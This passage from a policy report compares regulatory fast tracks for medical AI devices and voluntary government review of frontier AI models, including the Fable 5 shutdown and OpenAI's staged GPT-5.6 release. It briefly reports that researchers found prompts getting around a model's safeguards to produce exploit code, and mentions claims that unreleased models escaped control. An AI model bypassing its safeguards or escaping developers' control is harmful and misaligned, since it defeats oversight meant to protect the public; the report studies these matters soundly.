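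| SonderMind | Helps adults with moderate depression or anxiety through a phone app | The patient, alongside therapy or medication |

Becker's Behavioral Health describes both Limbic and Cadence as using generative AI, the kind that produces new text or speech. However, Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) points out that the treatment logic in Cadence's device consists of fixed rules, so any generative AI is probably elsewhere in the company's service. Limbic's device is the more novel of the two, since MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

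Limbic's agent holds 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone, so people with only a landline can use it too. Clinicians review the sessions, get safety alerts in real time and can take over. The company told Fierce Healthcare, in *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, that it had sent the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. The FDA therefore examined some material before admitting the device. But *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA's announcement of its first participant, stated that the agency had not yet evaluated the effectiveness of devices in the pilot.

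Cadence is unusual because it makes the device, employs the clinicians who check its proposals, and collects Medicare's payment. Its software developers can learn of problems quickly. But Innolitics notes that the clinicians' independence becomes an important question, and suggests tracking how often they reject a proposal. A 99.9% approval rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the check is a formality, and deliberately inserting a few wrong proposals would show which.

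### Does Medicare's money make TEMPO hard to refuse?

ACCESS began in July 2026 and will run for ten years. Under it, Medicare makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, and the amount depends on whether the patients' health improves. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic might reach 34 million people in Medicare, although only those with clinically significant depression or anxiety who join ACCESS would qualify. Morgan Lewis notes that companies making these kinds of technology have often struggled to get insurers to pay for it even after FDA authorisation, so payment may matter more to them than the time saved.

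A company that declines TEMPO can still earn ACCESS income later, because ACCESS organisations can also use devices that the FDA has authorised, as Hogan Lovells explains. If the company's De Novo request took as long as the two that the FDA decided in the second quarter of 2026, it would lose 11 to 16 months of that income, plus whatever it would have earned while gathering the evidence. A large firm with other products could probably bear the delay, but a start-up with one product and little cash might not.

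The limit on places also weakens the case that TEMPO is a de facto mandate. It has room for about 40 manufacturers, so most companies in these markets will have to manage without it. Companies that apply and are turned away may face a greater risk, since a rival inside the pilot could sign up the organisations they hoped to supply. Medicare's rates limit how much that business is worth. Limbic's chief executive called them pretty low and said companies have to find cheaper ways of providing care.

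The evidence so far suggests that the arrangement strongly attracts companies that lack authorisation and depend on Medicare patients, but puts little pressure on others. That could change if ACCESS organisations start to prefer TEMPO devices or if other insurers copy it.

### What TEMPO's data will be able to show

The FDA has not yet published any results. The first participants joined in July and August, and reports are due every six months, so the first would be due in early 2027.

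A study of Cadence's existing programme shows how hard the results may be to interpret. Among 23,638 patients, the share whose blood pressure was at its target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%, Innolitics reports. The study had no control group. People tend to join such a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, so a later reading would often be lower even without treatment. Only 57% were still taking measurements after a year, and those who continued may have been doing better than those who stopped. Treatment probably caused some of the improvement, since clinicians started or increased drugs more than 6,000 times, but the study cannot show how much.

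TEMPO calls for performance goals, and a company could meet a goal for the same reasons. A company that is paid more when patients improve has good reason to treat them well, but also to enrol patients who are likely to improve anyway. Medicare plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are, which should help.

ACCESS also provides a natural comparison group, which most fast tracks lack. Organisations that treat the same conditions without a TEMPO device have to report the same outcomes to Medicare. Researchers could compare patients with similar blood pressure, age and other illnesses in the two kinds of organisation. They would still have to allow for differences in staff and management. The comparison would also work better for blood pressure than for rare harms, such as a suicide that an AI therapist failed to predict.

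### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, a few weeks after naming its first TEMPO participant, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers, the problem that stopped Pre-Cert.

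According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper would judge risk on two scales: what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both scales, while one that adjusts insulin without anyone's approval would rank high on both.

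Limbic's agent shows why the scales might be hard to apply. It talks to patients directly, and a mistake with a suicidal patient could be fatal, but a clinician supervises and most conversations carry little danger. The FDA admits a device to TEMPO only if it would not present a potential for serious risk, so it presumably gave the supervision a good deal of weight. The rating would then depend on how well the clinicians supervise, which Limbic may not control once it sells the software to other organisations.

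For premarket review, the paper suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The device would first be tested on benchmarks without patients, and a clinical study would then confirm that it performs as intended, according to an FDA news release. This could suit software that can respond to almost any question, because nobody can test every conversation. But examiners trust a doctor who passes because people who do well on some questions tend to do well on others. An AI model can answer a hard question correctly and then fail an easier one, so a sample of its answers may predict the rest less reliably than a doctor's would.

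In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if there were more monitoring afterwards. It had refused Harrison.ai this trade four months earlier, but the two positions are compatible because the FDA would still review each device and could match the monitoring to the risk. Under Harrison.ai's petition, companies would have designed their own monitoring without a review.

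Trading faster market access for deeper oversight may also make more sense for conversational devices. Ordinary radiology software has a fixed task, and a good premarket test will find many of its faults. If the test for a conversational device misses more faults, shortening it gives up less protection. In the earlier worked example, a review that missed half of the bad products doubled the time a regulator could take to remove them. However, monitoring can face the same difficulty, because wrong answers are hard to count after release if nobody can define a correct one well enough to test for it.

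Device makers often build on a general-purpose model from another company. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover that model too. If the supplier updates the model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. A change control plan would not help unless the maker knew the update was coming. The paper raises the possibility of suppliers using device master files to give the FDA confidential information directly.

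More than 500 comments gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales and warned that rules calibrated badly in either direction could delay patients' access. The Chamber's members include device makers and suppliers of underlying models, who may disagree about which should do the monitoring.

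### Staged authorisation in the UK

In September 2026 a UK national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare proposed staged authorisation, the approach Utah uses in its acne pilot. TEMPO can be seen as a version with only two stages, ACCESS and then the whole market.

More stages would help most with harms that are too rare for a trial to find. Suppose an AI product seriously harms one patient in 2,000, and a regulator allows 1,000 patients in the first stage, 10,000 in the second and a million in the third. The first stage would have a 39% chance of including a case, and the second would include about five. If the regulator noticed those cases and stopped the rollout, between five and six patients would have been harmed across both stages, compared with about 500 if the product had been released to a million patients immediately.

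The benefit depends on someone being willing to stop the rollout. By the second stage, hospitals will have paid for the product and trained their staff, and a regulator may find it easier to let the next stage begin than to justify stopping it. A rule fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of serious errors, would make the decision less awkward. If permission also expired unless the company qualified for the next stage, a company with poor data could not gain by waiting.

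### The approaches compared

The table compares the approaches on the five terms of a trade. The entries for the discussion paper are possibilities that the FDA has raised.

| Approach | Who is eligible | What the regulator gives up | What the company owes | By when | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Cert | Companies that pass an appraisal | Part of each product review | Monitoring of products and of the company | Continuously | Possibly fuller reviews |
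| Harrison.ai petition | Companies with one relevant clearance | The 510(k) for further products | A monitoring plan, openness and user training | While the product is on sale | Ordinary enforcement, such as recalls |
| Change control plan | Devices whose plan the FDA has accepted | New filings for planned updates | The tests in the plan | Before each update | The update needs a new filing or cannot go ahead |
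| TEMPO | US makers that the FDA selects | Premarket authorisation within ACCESS | Performance data, then an application | A timeline discussed with the FDA | The FDA ends its discretion |
| Discussion paper | Generative AI devices | Some certainty before sale | Monitoring that matches the risk | Undecided | Undecided |
| UK staged authorisation | Medical AI | Full evidence before first use | Evidence from each stage | Before use widens | Limits stay or tighten |

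The petition had the weakest requirements after release. It set no deadline for a company to prove anything, and no result would automatically end sales. TEMPO and staged authorisation put more pressure on companies, which must produce evidence to reach more patients. In that respect they resemble an accelerated approval in which the company must finish the confirmatory trial before it can sell widely.

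Only two of these approaches have had a formal trial. Pre-Cert tested whether reviewers could use information about a company and found that they could use some of it, but the trial did not affect any patients. TEMPO is testing the full exchange on patients and has no results yet. Companies already use change control plans to update their software, but this is not evidence that the updates made patients safer. Nobody has tried the petition's exemption or the ideas in the discussion paper and the UK proposal.

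If more companies qualify for TEMPO's remaining places than the FDA can take, it could learn more from the pilot by drawing lots and admitting the rest a year later. Comparing the two groups during that year would show how early entry affects a company's sales and whether the companies left waiting lose customers to those admitted. The lottery would also help show whether patients do better when a device arrives early, if Medicare collected the same health outcomes from the organisations that had planned to use the delayed devices.

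## Voluntary review and legal incentives for frontier AI

The FDA can reward a device maker by waiving a review that the law requires. US officials can't offer this reward to frontier AI developers, because no federal statute requires approval before a model is released. Governments that want more oversight of these models have had to offer other incentives, such as protection from lawsuits, one set of rules in place of many, or official goodwill. In 2026 the US government relied mainly on goodwill and companies' fear of losing it.

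### The June 2026 order

Federal testing of frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then under another name, began testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

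In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began drafting a more formal review process. The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours before, saying he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

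Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
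3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The total delay can exceed the 30 days because the order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision and no limit on how long the partners can have the model before everyone else.

The order adds that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This only stops officials from citing the section as the basis for a licence. They keep every power that other laws give them.

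The administration finished the detailed framework in August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how capable a model must be to count as covered, or which test results would worry the government.

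### Fable 5 leaves the market and returns

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Amazon researchers found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards, leading it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

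Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

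Anthropic later tried to reproduce the Amazon findings. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government had the evidence they needed to repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to limit what attackers could do.

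In the earlier worked example, keeping a product on sale did more harm than good if the chance that it was bad exceeded 25%. Proof that Fable could do something older models could also do should barely have raised that chance, while proof of a new and dangerous capability would have raised it more.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, about 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for the government's tests, and to promptly report serious new ways around the safeguards. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, not as conditions for restoring Fable, though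 it made them on the day the controls ended.

Fable was removed within hours of a letter, while the FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena. A fast track requires a way to remove products quickly, but the government achieved that speed with Fable by omitting the published reasons and the chance to reply that had slowed the Makena case.

### OpenAI's delayed GPT-5.6

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request.

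The limited preview began on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that it covered 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, but DW quoted the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Altman publicly called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook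 to AI regulation*.

The release resembled staged authorisation, with 20 partners first and the public 13 days later, but nobody published what the first stage had to show before the second could begin. OpenAI's first partners were also less representative of later users than the first 100 patients in Utah's prescribing pilot, who use the acne service much as later patients will. The partners were organisations that the government trusted, so they were less likely than later users to try to misuse the model. Their experience could reveal bugs, but little about what criminals might do with the model.

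### Could a developer refuse?

Many observers concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which described the use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

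The White House was right about the law, since no order or statute made OpenAI wait, but OpenAI may still have had a commercial reason to agree. Suppose a day of lost general sales costs a developer the same in a delayed launch as in a shutdown. Agreeing delayed OpenAI's general sales by 13 days. If refusing risked a shutdown as long as Fable's, which lasted 19 days, agreeing was cheaper when the chance of a shutdown was above 13/19, or about 68%. But OpenAI, deciding in June, could not know how long a shutdown would last. If it feared 180 days, the threshold falls to about 7%. The uncertainty therefore put more pressure on OpenAI than a published 19-day penalty would have.

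A shutdown after launch also cuts off customers who have already built products on the model, which lowers both thresholds.

Government pressure fits the facts best of the three ways an option can become compulsory. A race for early sales cannot explain the review directly, because companies that accepted it released their models later. Competition did strengthen the government's leverage, since each lost day hurts a developer more when rivals are close behind. Inference from refusal also fits poorly. Customers would have to notice that a developer had declined the review and think worse of its model, but the process is so secret that they may never find out.

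Purchasing gives the government a quieter form of pressure. Earlier in 2026 a contract dispute had led the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but, as Tillipman notes, every other developer had seen what defiance could cost. She describes three ways in which federal buying could make the review mandatory without a licence:

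- Congress could make participation a condition of federal purchases.
- The White House could write it into purchasing rules.
- An individual agency could give bidders extra credit for taking part, and later refuse to consider those that had not.

A review program can become mandatory gradually. FedRAMP, a security check for cloud computing services, began as guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and Congress later wrote it into law. Frontier AI may follow the same path because most agencies can't test a model's hacking abilities themselves and will want to rely on someone else's assessment. Requirements can also spread to developers without government contracts, because a federal contractor that uses their models may have to pass its obligations on to them.

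Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch to test its safeguards, and it lost access to its market anyway. Londoño wrote that the episode showed that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, which goes beyond the facts because Anthropic had not refused. Taken alone, the episode is a reason to doubt that cooperation protects companies. According to Axios' source, OpenAI also began working with the administration before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

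Two launches in one month, under one president, are enough to show that the government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, despite an order that disclaims licensing. No developer refused, so the launches don't show what would happen to one that did. Judging whether the review made anyone safer would require knowing what the tests found, what OpenAI changed as a result, and what harm an immediate release would have done.

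The episode also has limited relevance to fast tracks. The government was adding review before release, not accepting less of it, so the episode provides no evidence that monitoring after release can replace a check before it. It is evidence that a company can find it hard to decline a formally optional check when the official offering it has other powers over the company.

The administration has since asked for more continuous oversight. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). By early December, a White House body had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin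 and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The deadline makes the commitment seem slightly less voluntary, and a developer that missed it would test how voluntary it is, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a more explicit bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would work as follows:

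1. A government commission licenses private oversight bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them. The body sets standards for safety and security and audits the developer regularly.
3. A developer that passes gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its model.

The developer would gain legal protection rather than faster market access, and the audits would continue after release. Ball argues that private bodies can hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency can.

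But if developers can choose their overseer, overseers may compete for customers by being lenient. Ball included several safeguards. The commission would audit the private bodies and renew their licences periodically, and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. A body could also withdraw certification from a developer that broke its standards. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

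These safeguards depend on the commission noticing lax oversight before it leads to a disaster. An overseer that asks few questions also records few violations, so the developers it oversees may appear to be behaving well. The commission would need to repeat some of the audits itself, or have a second overseer repeat them.

Shavell points out that liability works only up to what a company can pay. A large AI developer could pay in full for ordinary harms, such as fraud by a customer, so protecting it from lawsuits over them would remove a real reason to take care. For a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, the threat of a lawsuit is already too weak, so the public would lose less by giving it up. A better bargain might therefore protect certified developers only from very large claims over misuse, where good audits would matter more than the lost liability.

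The offer's value to developers is also uncertain, because courts have not settled how far a developer is responsible for what its customers do. If courts began holding developers liable for large sums, certification could become hard to decline, because insurers might require it and certified rivals would have lower legal costs. If courts usually sided with developers, few would have a reason to join.

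### Federal rules in place of state ones

Congress can also offer developers relief from differing state laws through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state rules on the same subject. A company would accept federal oversight and in return follow one set of rules.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, was an early bill of this kind. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered its safety rules the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that the draft would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Its sponsors replaced it in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but left states most of their authority over how people use AI.

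Preemption differs from the other incentives because a single company cannot accept or decline it. Once Congress passes the law, a developer that resisted federal oversight benefits as much as one that welcomed it. Preemption is a bargain with the whole industry, useful mainly for winning political support for a bill. It also leaves Congress little to withhold if the oversight works poorly, since restoring the state laws would take another act of Congress.

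Developers' support for such bills can depend heavily on the terms. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model. That would be in tension with the company's statement in June that the government should have the power to block such a release.

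### The EU's code of practice

The European Union offers developers an easier way to prove they are obeying the law. Its AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing severe risks, assess each model against it, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

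Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A signatory can use the code to show it complies with the Act, so it knows more clearly what the Commission expects and should face fewer requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show it has met them. Signing does not bring a model to market sooner.

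Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that a very large company could decline it in 2025, before the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began in August 2026. It is weaker evidence that small developers could do the same, because they would find it harder to build and defend their own method of compliance.

The code's requirements are also much the same as those in several American proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement across US states and other countries that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. As that becomes standard practice, signing the code adds less work for a developer, so there is less to gain by refusing.

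### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the main proposals largely no longer offered preemption as an incentive.

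Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest of the bills about release. It would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A fast track would also offer developers the most under this bill, because a regulator can shorten a review or grant provisional permission only where the law requires permission. OpenAI's 20-partner preview suggests one possible fast track, in which a developer might get approval for a limited group of users and then have to supply specified evidence before a wider release.

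The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Ball's plan would reduce liability for misuse by customers, which is a different situation, so a law could in principle include both provisions. Customers are partly responsible for what they do with a model, but usually only the developer could have prevented an action that no one asked for.

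Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Licensed verification organisations would also judge whether the precautions were good enough at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

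The July text defined "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about estimating such risks apply here too. A developer that expects enormous benefits could also use its own forecast to justify a large risk.

Its rule for verifiers was tougher than Ball's. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, even if the organisation had followed its procedures. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, but they might also list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to find.

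The July text also defined deployment to exclude access that a developer gives outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore have a model tested widely before release, though a regulator would have to watch for commercial launches that companies called evaluations.

### Whether vetting should be mandatory

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders in September to make safety standards and independent evaluations mandatory. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose, and that developers had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. Companies also have more reason to decline a voluntary check when they have more to hide.

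Opponents worry that officials would misuse the power. Londoño expects an approval system to bring political favouritism, capture by large companies and legal uncertainty, and thinks the danger is greater for AI because models produce speech. A government could delay a model whose answers it disliked and cite security as the reason. The Center for American Progress, which wants stronger safety rules, raised a similar fear about the present system, suggesting that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model as a "trusted partner".

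Delay is the other main drawback. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even a 90-day voluntary window was worthwhile, but acknowledged that participants would release models later than their competitors in a fast-moving field. They also questioned whether CAISI could keep up, since developers had recently released six frontier models in three months. At that pace, CAISI would have about six models to test at a time if each review took 90 days, compared with about two if each took 30. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million for its existing work.

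The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that a required review before release constrains developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An agency with too few testers would have to delay safe models or approve models without testing them properly. The institute also noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

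Londoño, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic differ on regulation, but all want Congress to replace the improvised process with a written one. Londoño wants clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. The events of June support this position. For example, a written standard for judging ways around safeguards might have settled in a day or two whether the Amazon findings justified a shutdown.

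The harder disagreement is over what happens when the regulator does nothing. A licensing law keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while a power to block lets the developer release it unless the regulator objects. A power to block suits faults that a company can fix, as Anthropic did in just over two weeks with its new filter. It is much less suitable for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe on the day it is released, or for one that the developer plans to let anyone download, since no regulator can recall the copies.

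Congress could require approval only for models that cross a published danger threshold, and set a deadline for each decision. It would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Releasing the model automatically would protect developers from indefinite delay, but with CAISI's present budget, the most dangerous models, which take the longest to test, could reach the public before their review is finished.

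## What monitoring after release catches in AI systems

Regulators have far more experience with medical AI in use than with frontier models, so medical devices offer the best evidence of how often oversight after release finds faults and how long that takes. For frontier models, most of the evidence comes from developers searching their own logs.

### Recalls of medical AI

Two recent studies traced which AI devices companies recalled after FDA authorisation. A recall can mean correcting or removing a device, and for software the correction is often an update. Both used the FDA's list of AI devices, so they cover mostly the same products and don't independently confirm each other.

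*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%) by the end of that period, a median of 458 days after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall records for 950 devices, which found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

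The median of 458 days covers only devices that companies have already recalled, and many devices on the list were too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that companies recall 3.4% of devices within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. More than half of the devices recalled within five years were therefore on the market for over a year before the recall.

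The danger can also continue after a recall starts, which is why the earlier worked example counted the time until people stopped using a bad product. When Lee and colleagues finished their search, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall means nobody has confirmed that hospitals have stopped using the faulty version, though they may have.

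Lee and colleagues concluded that review before sale may be overlooking early failures. Their best evidence is that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one, but the difference was smaller and much less certain after adjustment for other features of the devices. Having a study is also weak evidence that the study was good. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found clinical studies for 13 of the same 43 recalled devices, with details of the study's design for only four of the 13.

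If the link with clinical studies is real, some of these faults could probably have been found before sale, which counts against fast tracks that skip such studies. But a fault leads to a recall only if somebody finds it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Large companies also sell more copies and can afford more staff to investigate complaints, so they would find more faults even if their products were no worse.

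### Faults missing from the databases

Ren and colleagues also looked for reports about each device in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where reports appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Companies recalled 27% of the devices that had a report, so a report was a useful warning sign. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source, and MAUDE alone had reports for only 14. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, and some companies may have found the fault in their own testing before anyone complained.

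Even the 21 matches may not all have been early warnings, because Ren and colleagues recorded whether a report existed but not whether it came before the recall. Manufacturers issue European safety notices to announce corrective action, so a notice may describe the same correction as the US recall.

The reports often lack detail. For 18 devices, at least one report contained too little information to classify the problem, and companies had recalled half of those devices. The most common problem among recalled devices was that people had not used them as their makers expected. A test before sale can easily miss this kind of problem, and a report that includes only the device and the date doesn't help anyone fix it.

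*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated the accountability of the FDA's system for AI devices as "strong", partly because the agency has MAUDE and can order recalls. The recall studies suggest that the FDA's powers are stronger than its information. It can act against a faulty device only if it learns of the fault, and MAUDE, its main database, had no matching report for two-thirds of the recalled devices.

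### Drift in a sepsis model

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic provided a measured example of drift. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the 24 hospitals had 35% fewer patients once the pandemic began, but the model produced 43% more alerts a day. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level (1.43 / 0.65).

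The likely cause was a change in the patients. Hospitals postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and COVID-19, like sepsis, can cause fever and rapid breathing. A count of alerts doesn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021), the University of Michigan's hospital judged that too many were spurious and switched the model off in April 2020.

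The hospital noticed this drift within weeks because it interrupted the staff's work. If the model had instead begun to miss cases, it would have interrupted them less, and the hospital would have had to compare its output with patients' final diagnoses to find the problem.

### Who is looking

The FDA can order a company to study certain devices after release, but such studies seem to be rare for AI. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined the agency's public documents for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for postmarket surveillance. The documents may omit some studies, but the FDA evidently doesn't rely on such studies for most devices.

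The FDA itself has now begun to pay for monitoring. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical care, announced on December 3 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), hospitals will join an advisory group and supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will publish evaluations and interactive dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the last hospitals to join would not have a full year of data ready before 2028.

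Coverage may be a bigger difficulty than timing. Yesil puts the number of authorised AI devices at over 1,600. Suppose 50 hospitals join and each uses 20 of them. Even if no two used the same device, ECRI would see only 1,000. In practice, many hospitals buy the same popular products, so ECRI would learn a lot about those and nothing about most of the rest. Pooling the hospitals' data on the popular products would help in the same way as the registry the American College of Radiology wanted.

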